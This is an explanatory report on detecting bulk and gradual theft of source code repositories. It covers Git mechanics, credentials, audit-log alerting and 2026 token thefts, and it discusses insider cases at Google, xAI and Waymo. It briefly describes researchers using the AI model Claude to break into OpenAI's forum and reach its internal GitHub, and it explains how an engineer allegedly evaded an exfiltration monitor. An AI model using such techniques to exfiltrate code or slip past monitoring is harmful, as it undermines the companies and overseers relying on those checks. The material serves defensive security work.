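# Detecting bulk cloning and exfiltration of source code repositories

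## How source code is stored, copied and protected

Source code is the text that programmers write and other programs turn into running software. Companies that treat their source code as a trade secret keep it in repositories, which store the code and the history of its changes. A repository is usually on a central server, from which engineers and machines take copies. Exfiltration means taking this material out of the company's control without permission. A thief may copy many repositories in a short time, such as an afternoon (bulk cloning), or take small amounts over weeks or months so that each copy looks like normal work (gradual collection). Security teams look for both in the server's records. Gradual collection is much harder to catch, because an employee with legitimate access has no need to hurry.

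### Repositories, clones and fetches

Most software companies manage their repositories with Git, a version control system, which records changes to files so that people can go back to earlier versions. An engineer saves work in Git as a commit, a snapshot of every file in the project at that moment. If a file has not changed since the last commit, Git stores only a link to the identical earlier version, which reduces the space a long history takes up.

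A clone is a first full copy of a repository, made on another machine. By default, Git downloads every version of every file in the project's history. If the server's disk fails, administrators can usually restore the repository from almost any engineer's clone, losing little more than some server settings. This completeness is also a security risk, because one clone normally exposes everything the project has ever contained, including abandoned experiments and passwords that someone committed and later deleted.

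An engineer who has cloned a repository can browse its history or compare this month's version of a file with last month's while offline, because Git reads the data from the local disk. The server therefore logs the clone but not any later reading of the copy.

A fetch is a later transfer that brings an existing copy up to date. It downloads the current branches (parallel lines of work on the same code) and whatever Git needs to complete their histories. The size of a fetch depends on how much colleagues have changed since the last one, so it may be only a few files after a quiet night but much larger after a long holiday. Someone who made a clone for good reasons two years ago can keep it current with the same fetch that every engineer runs in the morning.

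According to Git's *About Version Control*, older centralized systems such as Subversion and Perforce keep all versions on a single server from which users check out files, which gives administrators fine-grained control over who can do what. Perforce users get files with the "sync" command. According to Perforce's *Sync files*, the command delivers only files within the user's workspace view, a list of the parts of the store that appear on that user's machine, and the server tracks which revisions the user already has to avoid sending them again. Perforce also checks that the user has permission to read each file, so a defender has control over, and some evidence about, access to individual files.

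That advantage depends on how carefully the company sets its permissions. Users ordinarily choose their own view, and one command can sync a whole directory tree, so an engineer with read access to all the code can copy all of it. Perforce administrators can still deny a user access to a particular folder, whereas a person who is allowed to clone a Git repository ordinarily gets all of it. To keep some Git users away from some code, a company usually has to put that code in a separate repository.

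### Platforms and credentials

A code hosting platform is a server product that stores repositories and controls access to them. GitHub and GitLab are the best known. The platform also keeps an audit log, which records who did what to which repository, when, and with which credential.

People access code on a platform through a browser or through Git on the command line, and the two require different credentials. In a browser, an engineer logs in with a password and a second factor, with a passkey, or through the company's single sign-on. A session cookie then keeps them logged in; GitHub typically marks a session for deletion after two weeks without activity. Git on the command line used to accept the account password too, but GitHub's *Git password authentication is shutting down* (2021) set 13 August 2021 as the end date, and Git users have since needed a token or an SSH key.

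An SSH key is a pair of linked files. The private half stays on the engineer's machine, the platform holds the public half, and the machine can prove that it has the private half without sending it. An access token is a single string that lets a program act with the rights of an account without its password. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* distinguishes classic tokens, which can reach every repository their owner can reach, from fine-grained tokens, which the owner can restrict to chosen repositories. When Git asks for a username with the token, GitHub ignores the username and authenticates by the token alone. Anyone who has the token can therefore use its access without the second factor that protects the browser login.

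Machines also need credentials. A deploy key is an SSH key that gives access to a single repository, typically so that a server can pull the code it will run. The table draws on GitHub's published reference list of credentials for security incidents.

| Credential | Belongs to | Reach | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic access token | A user account | Every repository the user can access, within the token's scopes | No fixed end; lapses after a year unused |
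| Fine-grained access token | A user account | One owner's repositories, or a selection of them | Up to a year, or no expiry |
| User SSH key | A user account | Repositories the user can access | No fixed end; lapses after a year unused |
| Deploy key | A repository | That repository, read-only by default | No expiry |
| App installation token | An installed app | Repositories granted to the app | One hour |
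| Build job token | One run of an automated job | The repository that contains the job | Until the job ends |

Classic tokens and deploy keys deserve a defender's attention. Owners of a GitHub organization can list and revoke the fine-grained tokens that reach their code, but they can't directly view individual classic tokens, which are broader. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that a deploy key usually has no passphrase and stays active after the person who created it loses access to the repository, so the key keeps working after an engineer leaves the company.

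Much of the traffic on a platform comes from automated build systems, which convert source code into a form that a computer can execute. GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains that, under the practice of that name, a server builds and tests software whenever an engineer uploads a change or on a set schedule. On GitHub, a job can start on a fresh virtual machine and copy the repository onto it before doing anything else. A busy company's build system may therefore legitimately copy the same code all day long. It also holds many passwords and keys, because its tools have to authenticate to one another. NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), a guide from two United States security agencies, describes attackers who used exposed secrets of this sort to gain initial access.

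### Who takes the code

The simplest case is theft by an employee, who uses their own credentials, knows where the valuable code is and probably knows the security policy too. An outsider using a stolen account starts with much less. According to NSA and CISA, such an outsider would want a developer's personal token, SSH key, browser cookie or login password. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on insider threats, reports the usual division into "traitors", who know the systems and act under their own names, and "masqueraders", who act under somebody else's and may know far less. The categories overlap, since an employee can use legitimate access to get into a colleague's account and steal through that.

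An outsider has to look around for the right repository, which leaves log entries that the account's real owner would not have produced. An employee who already knows where the code is can go straight to it, quite possibly in a repository they work on every day. Homoliak and colleagues cite the security researcher Steven Bellovin's judgement that misuse of legitimate access is the hardest kind of insider attack to detect.

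A program can act for either of them. It may be a ten-line script, an altered build job, or an AI coding agent working with an engineer's rights. The audit log then shows the credential the program used, and the defender has to work out who started it. Platforms have started to provide some help with this. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes a feed, currently in preview, of what its Copilot agents do in their sessions.

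Google's security team built a detector, described in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), around the two human cases: a rogue employee who abuses authorized access, and an honest one whom an outsider has tricked or whose credentials an outsider has stolen. They assume that in both cases the account will behave unlike those of other employees with the same role and access. This assumption seems fair for the outsider but is much weaker for an engineer who steals their own project's code a little at a time, which is the main reason gradual collection is hard to detect.

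### What makes a stolen copy usable

Besides its source files, a modern product depends on libraries, tools and procedures that NSA and CISA include in the term "software supply chain". A thief who wants to run the product has to reproduce a fair part of that chain. A usable copy has enough code, configuration and build tooling to run or rebuild the system elsewhere. Configuration specifies the settings, machines and data sources the software uses. Build tooling is the scripts and internal programs that turn source code into executable software. Large companies often keep these in separate repositories run by a different team.

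A thief who rebuilds a system on other machines can often replace its secrets (passwords and keys) with new ones. But the original secrets may be the only way to download a private library that the build requires, and they may also give access to the company's live databases. Engineers sometimes leave secrets in the code, and NSA and CISA list access keys written directly into configuration templates among the common risks.

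A thief can take the parts of a usable copy at different times. Each Git clone carries its history, so parts cloned months apart will still fit together when restored to a common date. A defender who examines one week at a time may see every clone without noticing that together they make a usable copy. Some thefts do serious harm even though they take much less than a usable copy. A competitor who wants one idea may need only one file. Kantchelian and colleagues designed their system with such thefts in mind, and give chip design plans as an example of a single item worth stealing.

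Discussion of theft from AI companies has centred on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Training code is also valuable to a thief because it contains the methods a company uses to make its models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls such methods algorithmic secrets. It argues that they let their holder train powerful models with fewer resources, or reach capabilities that others lack, and that companies increasingly decline to publish them. It also judges that their security is probably more neglected than that of weights.

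Weights lose value quickly, too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing power spent on training levels off while the power spent on running models grows. Stealing weights would then save the thief only the cost of training an equal model, and the thief would still have to pay to run it. That training cost has been falling about fourfold a year, so after two years it is about a sixteenth of what it was. The fall comes from better hardware and better algorithms, and training code contains those algorithms.

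The case has limits, because training code also ages and is of little use without the chips and data to train on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends protecting the data, the model's architecture and every stage of training, but describes finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target. That is plausible for a thief who wants a model now, but a well-funded rival who plans to build the next one has more reason to want the code. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank security work by importance. Hardware protection for weights, code and data ranked fourth. It protects them while they are in use on a processor, but does not stop an engineer from cloning the repository.

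### One log line, two explanations

Suppose an engineer gets a new laptop and clones the eleven repositories her team uses. The next day, a colleague who has secretly accepted a job at a rival clones the same repositories from his company laptop, using his usual token. Apart from the names and times, the log entries for both can be identical, and they don't show where the files go next.

Investigating everyone who clones eleven repositories would probably produce too many false alarms. A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent events, or innocent people, that it flags. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs ten million events a day, where a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms daily and analysts would soon stop reading them. Their team at Google set a budget of ten investigations a day, which at ten million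 events allows about one false alarm per million. The events they monitored were openings of documents, database tables and internal web services. A log of clones and fetches will usually be much shorter, but innocent events will still far outnumber thefts, because engineers copy code constantly and very few of them steal it.

Kantchelian and colleagues argue that alarms based on volume catch only egregious thefts, and only after the data has gone. Gradual collection never reaches the volume needed to trigger such an alarm.

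Companies have four kinds of defence against bulk copying. First, they log each transfer and raise an alert when an account exceeds a fixed limit. Second, they use software to rank departures from a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal access for a person, team or repository. Third, they confine the code. They may segment it so that each person can read only the parts their work needs, which is hard to arrange in a monorepo (one repository that holds most or all of a company's code). Or they may move the work to a cloud development environment, a remote machine where engineers edit and run code that is never stored on their laptops. Fourth, they plant decoys called honeytokens, which are credentials or files with no legitimate use. Any use of a honeytoken raises an alarm, so it can expose even a thief who works slowly, but only if the thief uses it.

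## Code thefts through stolen developer accounts and tokens

In 2026 outsiders used stolen credentials to copy private code from Grafana Labs, GitHub, CrowdSec, Meta and 1Password, among others. These cases are a fair test of repository records because several of the thieves cloned in bulk, which an audit log should show better than other kinds of theft. Some of the companies have published dates, and Grafana Labs a timeline to the minute, but the companies have said much less publicly about how they noticed the thefts.

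In June 2016, GitHub (2016) reported that someone had tried email addresses and passwords from earlier breaches of other online services on a large number of GitHub accounts, and had got into some whose owners had reused their passwords. According to techyes' *LastPass confirms attackers stole some source code*, the password manager LastPass told its users in August 2022 that an intruder had taken parts of its source code through a compromised developer account. In 2026, thieves mostly went after access tokens, which are stored in files and in memory on developers' machines.

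### From a poisoned package to a copied repository

Most of the thefts of May 2026 trace back to TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building web applications. Developers download it from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). Installing any of them ran code that stole GitHub tokens, SSH keys and cloud credentials from the machine. The attackers published under a trusted identity, according to an entry in GitLab's advisory database, so the packages looked genuine. Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that the whole upload took less than six minutes and that an outside researcher caught it within 20 minutes. The wider campaign is called Mini Shai-Hulud.

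The thefts that followed have a common pattern. Attackers alter a tool that developers trust. A laptop or build server installs the altered version, often automatically, and the malicious code collects whatever credentials it finds there. The attackers, or people they pass the credentials to, then use a token to copy the repositories it gives access to, presumably with a script, since there can be thousands of them.

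The victim's audit log covers only the last step, when the thief uses a valid token to copy repositories. A detector therefore has to rely on how many repositories the account copies, how fast, from which network address, and whether this is normal for the account.

One such theft can supply the credentials for the next. Nx Console is an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and has 2.2 million installs and a verified publisher badge. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*, an attacker got an Nx developer's GitHub credentials through the TanStack compromise. At 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attacker used that developer's identity to upload a malicious version of the extension. No other Nx administrator had to approve the upload. Microsoft had removed the malicious version from its marketplace by 12:48, but it had already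 reached a laptop at GitHub.

### Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs makes monitoring software, most of it open source, and keeps private repositories for internal tools and some features of its cloud service. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives the fullest public account of any of these thefts. The malicious code first ran on Grafana's build servers at 19:21 UTC on 11 May and leaked credentials. The company noticed, and replaced the credentials it believed the attackers had, but it missed one, apparently belonging to an automated account called grafana-delivery-bot.

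| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May, 07:21 | An attacker makes a first malicious change to code through the bot account |
| 14 May, 13:28 | Copying of repositories begins |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | The security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | The team confirms the theft |
| 16 May, 19:33 | The team has suspended or replaced all credentials it knows the theft affected |

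The security team learned of the copying on a Saturday morning, about 43 hours after it began and eleven and a half hours after the demand became public. By then the attacker had cloned the company's entire repository collection. The team needed another nine hours to confirm the claim. The company has not said when the copying ended.

Grafana Labs was on alert that week because it had known for days that credential thieves had reached its build servers. The attacker changed code six hours before starting to copy it, but the published timeline contains no alarm from either the change or the cloning. The attacker's use of a bot account may help explain this, since a burst of copying can look less odd from a build system than from an engineer. After the GitHub theft, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) advised companies to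 check their build logs for unexpected cloning, especially by bot and service accounts.

The 43 hours depended more on when the thief made contact than on Grafana Labs' monitoring, because an extortionist has to get in touch to be paid. A rival who wanted to use the code would have kept quiet, and the timeline gives no indication of how long the company would then have taken to notice the theft.

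Grafana Labs refused to pay. It froze all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May. It scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 applications that had access to its GitHub account. Mandiant, an incident response firm hired to check its findings, found no evidence of tampering in production repositories. Grafana Labs has since built a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and has begun to divide its repositories among separate GitHub organizations. It lists "additional alerting" among the improvements but doesn't describe the alerts.

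### GitHub

The largest theft by published count was from GitHub. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), the company "detected and contained" the compromise of one employee's device on Monday 18 May, and traced it to a poisoned VS Code extension. The post did not name the extension, but Jeff Cross, the head of Nx, later confirmed that it was Nx Console.

The number of repositories comes from the thieves. *GitHub Investigates TeamPCP Claimed Breach of 4,000 Repositories* (Apostol) reports that a group called TeamPCP first claimed about 4,000. The group later said about 3,800, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far. GitHub thus confirmed the rough scale but not the exact figure, though the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and others have since repeated 3,800 as fact. TeamPCP asked for at least $50,000. Infosecurity Magazine reports that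 the price rose to $95,000 in a later advertisement, apparently placed with another group, Lapsus$.

The malicious extension went online at 12:30 UTC on the Monday. If GitHub stopped the copying by midnight that night at its California headquarters, the thieves had at most eighteen and a half hours and must have averaged more than 200 repositories an hour. They may have had somewhat longer, because a stolen token could have kept working after the laptop was isolated, and GitHub was still replacing secrets on Tuesday.

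Even a crude limit on cloning should flag an employee's account that clones 200 repositories an hour. GitHub hasn't said whether such an alert went off, and its wording is equally consistent with detection by security software on the laptop. GitHub was quick compared with the other cases but still lost about 3,800 repositories, which supports the argument by Kantchelian and colleagues that volume alerts tend to go off after the data has been taken. The loss also means that one employee's machine could probably reach all of those repositories.

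GitHub promised to publish a fuller report when its investigation ended. The investigation was still open on 26 May, when the company announced that it was replacing the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of its platform that customers host themselves. Neither that announcement nor the original post identifies the credential the thieves used or the signal that led to the theft's detection.

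### CrowdSec

CrowdSec, a French security company, took nearly four months to learn that its code had been stolen. When an engineer left in May, the company removed his other access but kept his GitHub account open so that he could finish some work. A malicious TanStack package compromised his laptop. On 22 May an attacker used an OAuth token from his account to copy about 170 private repositories. OAuth tokens let an application act for a user. CrowdSec closed the account three days later, but did not yet know about the copying.

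The code appeared on an online forum on 16 September, 117 days after it was copied. CrowdSec (2026) acknowledged the leak on 17 September, after a French website that tracks data leaks alerted the company. CrowdSec found no trace of the token in the GitHub logs it could check, and the token no longer existed. GitHub's support staff then traced the token's history, and CrowdSec says their findings confirmed its suspicion of TanStack. GitHub evidently had records that CrowdSec could not see, or could no longer see, so how long a platform keeps each kind of log matters a great deal after four months.

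The stolen code contained one working credential, which could only publish messages to a single notification channel. Somebody tried to use it on 17 August, a month before the code went public. This may have been an early warning of the leak, but CrowdSec learned of it only in September.

CrowdSec's first statement was also partly wrong. On 17 September the company wrote that the leak contained no client data or names. A day later it reported that the archive held the email addresses of 83 users and the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors from 2020. Other companies' early statements about what a thief did not get also deserve caution.

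CrowdSec played down the value of the code itself, saying it works only with the company's own data and tools. If so, the 170 repositories did not amount to a usable copy. But they revealed how many detections CrowdSec requires before it adds an internet address to its public blocklist. The company had kept this threshold private and says it can change it.

TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) quotes Jen Waltz, a security consultant, who calls this sort of extension the most common favour in engineering. She advises revoking a leaver's tokens, SSH keys and deploy keys one by one before removing the account. She also recommends that any extension have an end date enforced by the platform and cover only named repositories. Limiting the engineer to the repositories he still needed would probably have reduced the amount of code stolen, even if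 nobody had noticed the theft.

### OpenAI and Mistral AI

The TanStack malware also reached two companies that develop AI models. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) describes how the malware affected two employees' devices and the attackers accessed a "limited subset" of the repositories those employees could reach. By OpenAI's account, the attackers took only some credentials and no other code. Because the repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, the company replaced them and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

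OpenAI's finding that the attackers accessed its code without copying it is plausible, since the malware was built to search for credentials. But OpenAI made this finding itself, two days after the attack, and although it hired an outside forensics firm, it has not explained how it ruled out copying. At Grafana Labs and CrowdSec, attackers stole credentials first and took the code three and eleven days later, respectively. OpenAI says it has replaced every credential in the affected repositories and has seen no further access by the attackers.

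OpenAI had begun to introduce a setting that makes developers' machines refuse any package younger than a minimum age, but the two devices did not have it yet. Researchers caught the TanStack packages within 20 minutes, and the bad version of Nx Console was on Microsoft's marketplace for 18 minutes, so a one-day delay would probably have kept both off most machines. The delay depends on somebody else examining the new version in the meantime. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly suggests switching off automatic updates of editor extensions where security matters most. Either measure stops the attack before anything reaches the audit log.

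OpenAI's code was exposed again in June. Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI's user forum and found a fault in the single sign-on system that employees use. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that they took over an employee's account and reached the company's internal GitHub environment. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

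The researchers themselves reported the problem to OpenAI about three hours after entering the forum, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours of the report. According to Deutscher, they took over the employee's account only after reporting the problem, to find out how much access the flaw gave. The episode shows that an outsider could reach the code, but it is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would have noticed a thief there, because the company already knew that someone was inside.

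Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, and its attackers give different accounts of the attack. Mistral (2026) states that the attack involved one developer's device, had no impact on its global infrastructure, and led to the publication of tampered versions of its software packages. The company last updated its advisory on 14 May and may have closed the investigation that day. TeamPCP offered to sell, for $25,000, what it described as 450 internal repositories totalling 5 gigabytes, including code for training and fine-tuning models. The repository count and size appear in Rankiteo's *Mistral AI*, a digest that repeats the group's claims. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* described the claims as unverified at the time.

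Another digest, GajShield's *teampcp hackers advertise mistral ai code repos for sale*, reports that Mistral confirmed attackers had compromised a "codebase management system" but not its hosted services or user data. Sellers offered Mistral code again in September. The company denied a new breach, and Amir (2026) observed in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the material looked a lot like May's leak. So some Mistral code very probably leaked in May. However, the figure of 450 repositories is still only the thieves' claim, and nobody has shown that the stolen code is enough to rebuild Mistral's training system.

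### The autumn disclosures

In October, Meta began notifying about 1,500 people, most of them its employees in the United States, that hackers had taken personal data and code from its GitHub repositories (Kovacs, 2026, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*). According to InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Kovacs's story, the attackers used one employee's stolen credentials, and Meta had discovered the intrusion several weeks earlier. Meta said about 99% of the stolen data was business data, including code for some of its products. Employees had stored the personal data in the repositories by mistake, against company policy.

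Meta has since replaced the secrets it found in the repositories and introduced scans for user data that should not be there. The scans will reduce the harm of another theft but will not make one easier to detect. Meta has not disclosed how many repositories the thieves copied, over what period, or how it discovered the theft. It also has not linked the theft to TanStack.

1Password (2026), the maker of a password manager, disclosed a similar intrusion on 25 November. An attacker had used an employee's corporate GitHub account and a stolen token to copy source code from private repositories. The attacker also added malicious code to the company's own services, which then downloaded customers' names and email addresses. The attacker could not access customers' stored passwords, because the company does not hold the keys to them. 1Password began to investigate "indications" of the intrusion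 on 19 November, but it has not said what they were or when the copying began. It added new detections "for this kind of attack", which suggests that its existing ones were inadequate.

Credential thieves can also spread their activity across many accounts. In October, The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) described a campaign that tried to extract 3,174 secrets. The headline figures average about sixteen repositories per account, which is not many for a busy engineer, so a limit set to catch bulk cloning would probably miss it.

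### How long discovery took

The table shows the time from the start of the copying to when the company learned of it, as far as the published dates allow. The times for GitHub and for OpenAI in May are upper limits because they start from the release of the malicious software.

| Company | Repositories | Way in | Time to discovery | Source of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs | All | Credential missed in a rotation | About 43 hours | Ransom demand |
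| GitHub | About 3,800 (attackers' figure, which GitHub finds broadly consistent) | One employee's device | Under 19 hours | Not published |
| CrowdSec | About 170 private | Former employee's OAuth token | 117 days | A website that tracks leaks |
| OpenAI, May | A "limited subset"; only credentials taken, by its account | Two employee devices | Two days at most | Not published |
| OpenAI, June | Not published; access only | Employee account, through single sign-on | About three hours after the forum break-in | The researchers |
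| Mistral | 450 (attackers' figure); none stated by the company | One developer's device | Not published | Not published |
| Meta | Not published | One employee's credentials | Not published | Not published |
| 1Password | Not published | Employee's account and token | Not published | Not published |

In every case where the source of the alarm is public, it was someone outside the company. None of the eight accounts credits an audit log or a cloning alert with the discovery. That does not prove that such alerts failed. GitHub and OpenAI reacted so quickly in May that they probably had an internal warning, and security teams have good reason not to disclose what triggers their alerts. Thefts that an alert stopped after a few repositories are also unlikely to make the news, so public cases over-represent failures. Some of these companies quite possibly never set an alert on cloning, in which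 case their logs may have contained evidence that nobody looked at.

The cases give defenders less reason to expect outsiders to reveal themselves by searching for the right repository. A thief whose token gives access to every repository can clone them all and search the copies later. This leaves one large burst of cloning instead of a trail of unusual lookups. The burst should be easier to detect, but at Grafana Labs it went unnoticed, or at least unreported, for almost two days.

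An employee who collects code gradually produces no burst of activity and has no reason to send a ransom demand or post the code on a forum. The CrowdSec theft is the closest case to this. If the departing engineer had copied the same 170 repositories himself, the platform would have recorded much the same events, with his account using a token with his rights to copy code that the company still allowed him to read. The network address might have revealed the outsider if someone had checked it before the account was closed.

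## Code thefts by employees

Companies rarely announce that an employee has taken their code, so most public knowledge of such thefts comes from court papers, which vary in how much they establish. An indictment or a civil complaint contains one side's allegations, a settlement ends a dispute without deciding who was right, and a guilty plea may cover only a small part of what prosecutors alleged. The papers from cases at Google, xAI and Waymo are detailed enough to show how each company found out. As far as they show, none of the three discoveries began with an alert from a repository.

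### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs AI workloads in its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he later took material that Google restricted to employees whose work related to it. Ding's work related to it, so he did not need to bypass any access controls.

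The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised this to more than 1,000 in February 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a later government total of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The trial focused on 105 of the documents, which prosecutors singled out as confidential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

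The dates in the table come from the 2024 indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to a personal cloud account |
| 13 June 2022 | Emails from the head of a Chinese startup show that it has offered him the post of chief technology officer |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches his own startup to investors in Beijing |
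| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns, giving 5 January as his last day |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the pitch, searches its logs and finds the earlier uploads |

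This is the closest case on public record to gradual collection. The 1,255 documents were spread over almost a year, or about 25 a week, which is probably a normal amount for an engineer in Ding's job to read. The uploads to a personal account were much more unusual, and Google had a system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding evaded it by changing the format of the material before uploading it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

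Google's logs nevertheless recorded the uploads, and investigators found them there on 29 December, 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last one in the series. Investigators could reconstruct the theft from these records, but no alarm had led anyone to it. Google was also running Facade, the detector that Kantchelian and colleagues built, throughout this period. Facade monitors the opening of documents, among other events, but the indictment contains no mention of it. Ding's work gave him reason to open these files, so his activity may well have looked normal.

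Google's best chance to find Ding's other uploads came on 8 December, when it already knew that he had sent company files to a personal account. The same logs could have revealed them that day, but according to the indictment, Google found them only three weeks later, after it had heard about the investor conference. In the meantime Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. A company that catches an employee in one suspicious transfer should immediately search that person's whole history. This takes far less work than watching everyone closely, and false positives matter less because the company already has a reason to look.

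Google also had a rule that raised an alert if an employee logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. In December 2023, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The indictment does not establish whether Ding logged in from there, so there may have been no login to compare with the badge scan. Investigators discovered the deception by watching surveillance footage.

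Repository records would probably have been of little use in detecting Ding's copying, however closely Google monitored them. The four trade secrets in the first indictment were all specifications of chips, systems or software, and Courthouse News describes the sources he copied from as internal documents. Logs of clones and fetches do not cover design documents stored outside the repository. The specifications were also far from a usable copy of Google's platform, although one of his startup's documents claimed that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" it.

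In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026).

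Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This should worry defenders, because a disorganized thief took documents for almost a year and Google found most of the theft only after he had publicly presented himself as the head of a rival company.

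### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across the company's entire technology stack. The complaint's claims are allegations, though xAI also says Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement and in two meetings, with his lawyer present.

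xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned on 28 July and left on 1 August, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that would start on 19 August. xAI found the copying on 11 August, in what it calls a routine review of logs from security software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration.

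The complaint contains no count of files or gigabytes. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes Li as accused of stealing the "entire code base". If that is accurate, the theft could have produced a usable copy, which Ding's specifications could not. But this is only an allegation, and xAI said in the complaint that it was still investigating the extent of the theft.

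Of the three companies, xAI found out fastest and was the only one whose own monitoring led it to the main theft. It still took 17 days, and by then Li had been gone for ten days. The software recorded the transfer but evidently did not stop it, and nobody acted on the record until the review. If xAI had checked Li's records when he resigned, it would have had four days to question him while he was still an employee. Instead, it relied on a certificate Li signed on his last day, stating that he had returned everything. Google had accepted a similar statement from Ding.

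The delay also made the files harder to recover. xAI alleges that on the day Li received its demand letter, he changed the password to the account that held the files, and that he later said through his lawyer that he did not remember the new one. It also alleges that he deleted system logs. The security software's record survived, perhaps because xAI kept it somewhere other than the laptop.

The code hosting platform might have recorded nothing unusual on 25 July, because an engineer who works on the whole system may already have most of its code cloned on a company laptop. It is unclear from the complaint whether Li also made new clones that day, but xAI does not mention repository logs and credits the discovery to software that detects data leaving the company.

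In the decisions reported so far, no court has ruled on whether Li stole trade secrets. On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It required Li to hand over devices and accounts for examination and barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. Lin left open whether Li could refuse to comply with parts of the order under the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination.

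xAI also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The dismissal concerns OpenAI's conduct and does not clear Li.

### Anthony Levandowski at Waymo

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He resigned in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that summer. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from the server that held the project's hardware designs about six weeks before he resigned.

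Of the three cases, this is the only one whose main source was a version control server. The server ran Subversion, an older centralized system, and held circuit board designs and similar files. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had to install special software on his laptop to reach it, which suggests that he did not normally use it. A very large download by someone with little history on the server is among the easiest patterns to detect.

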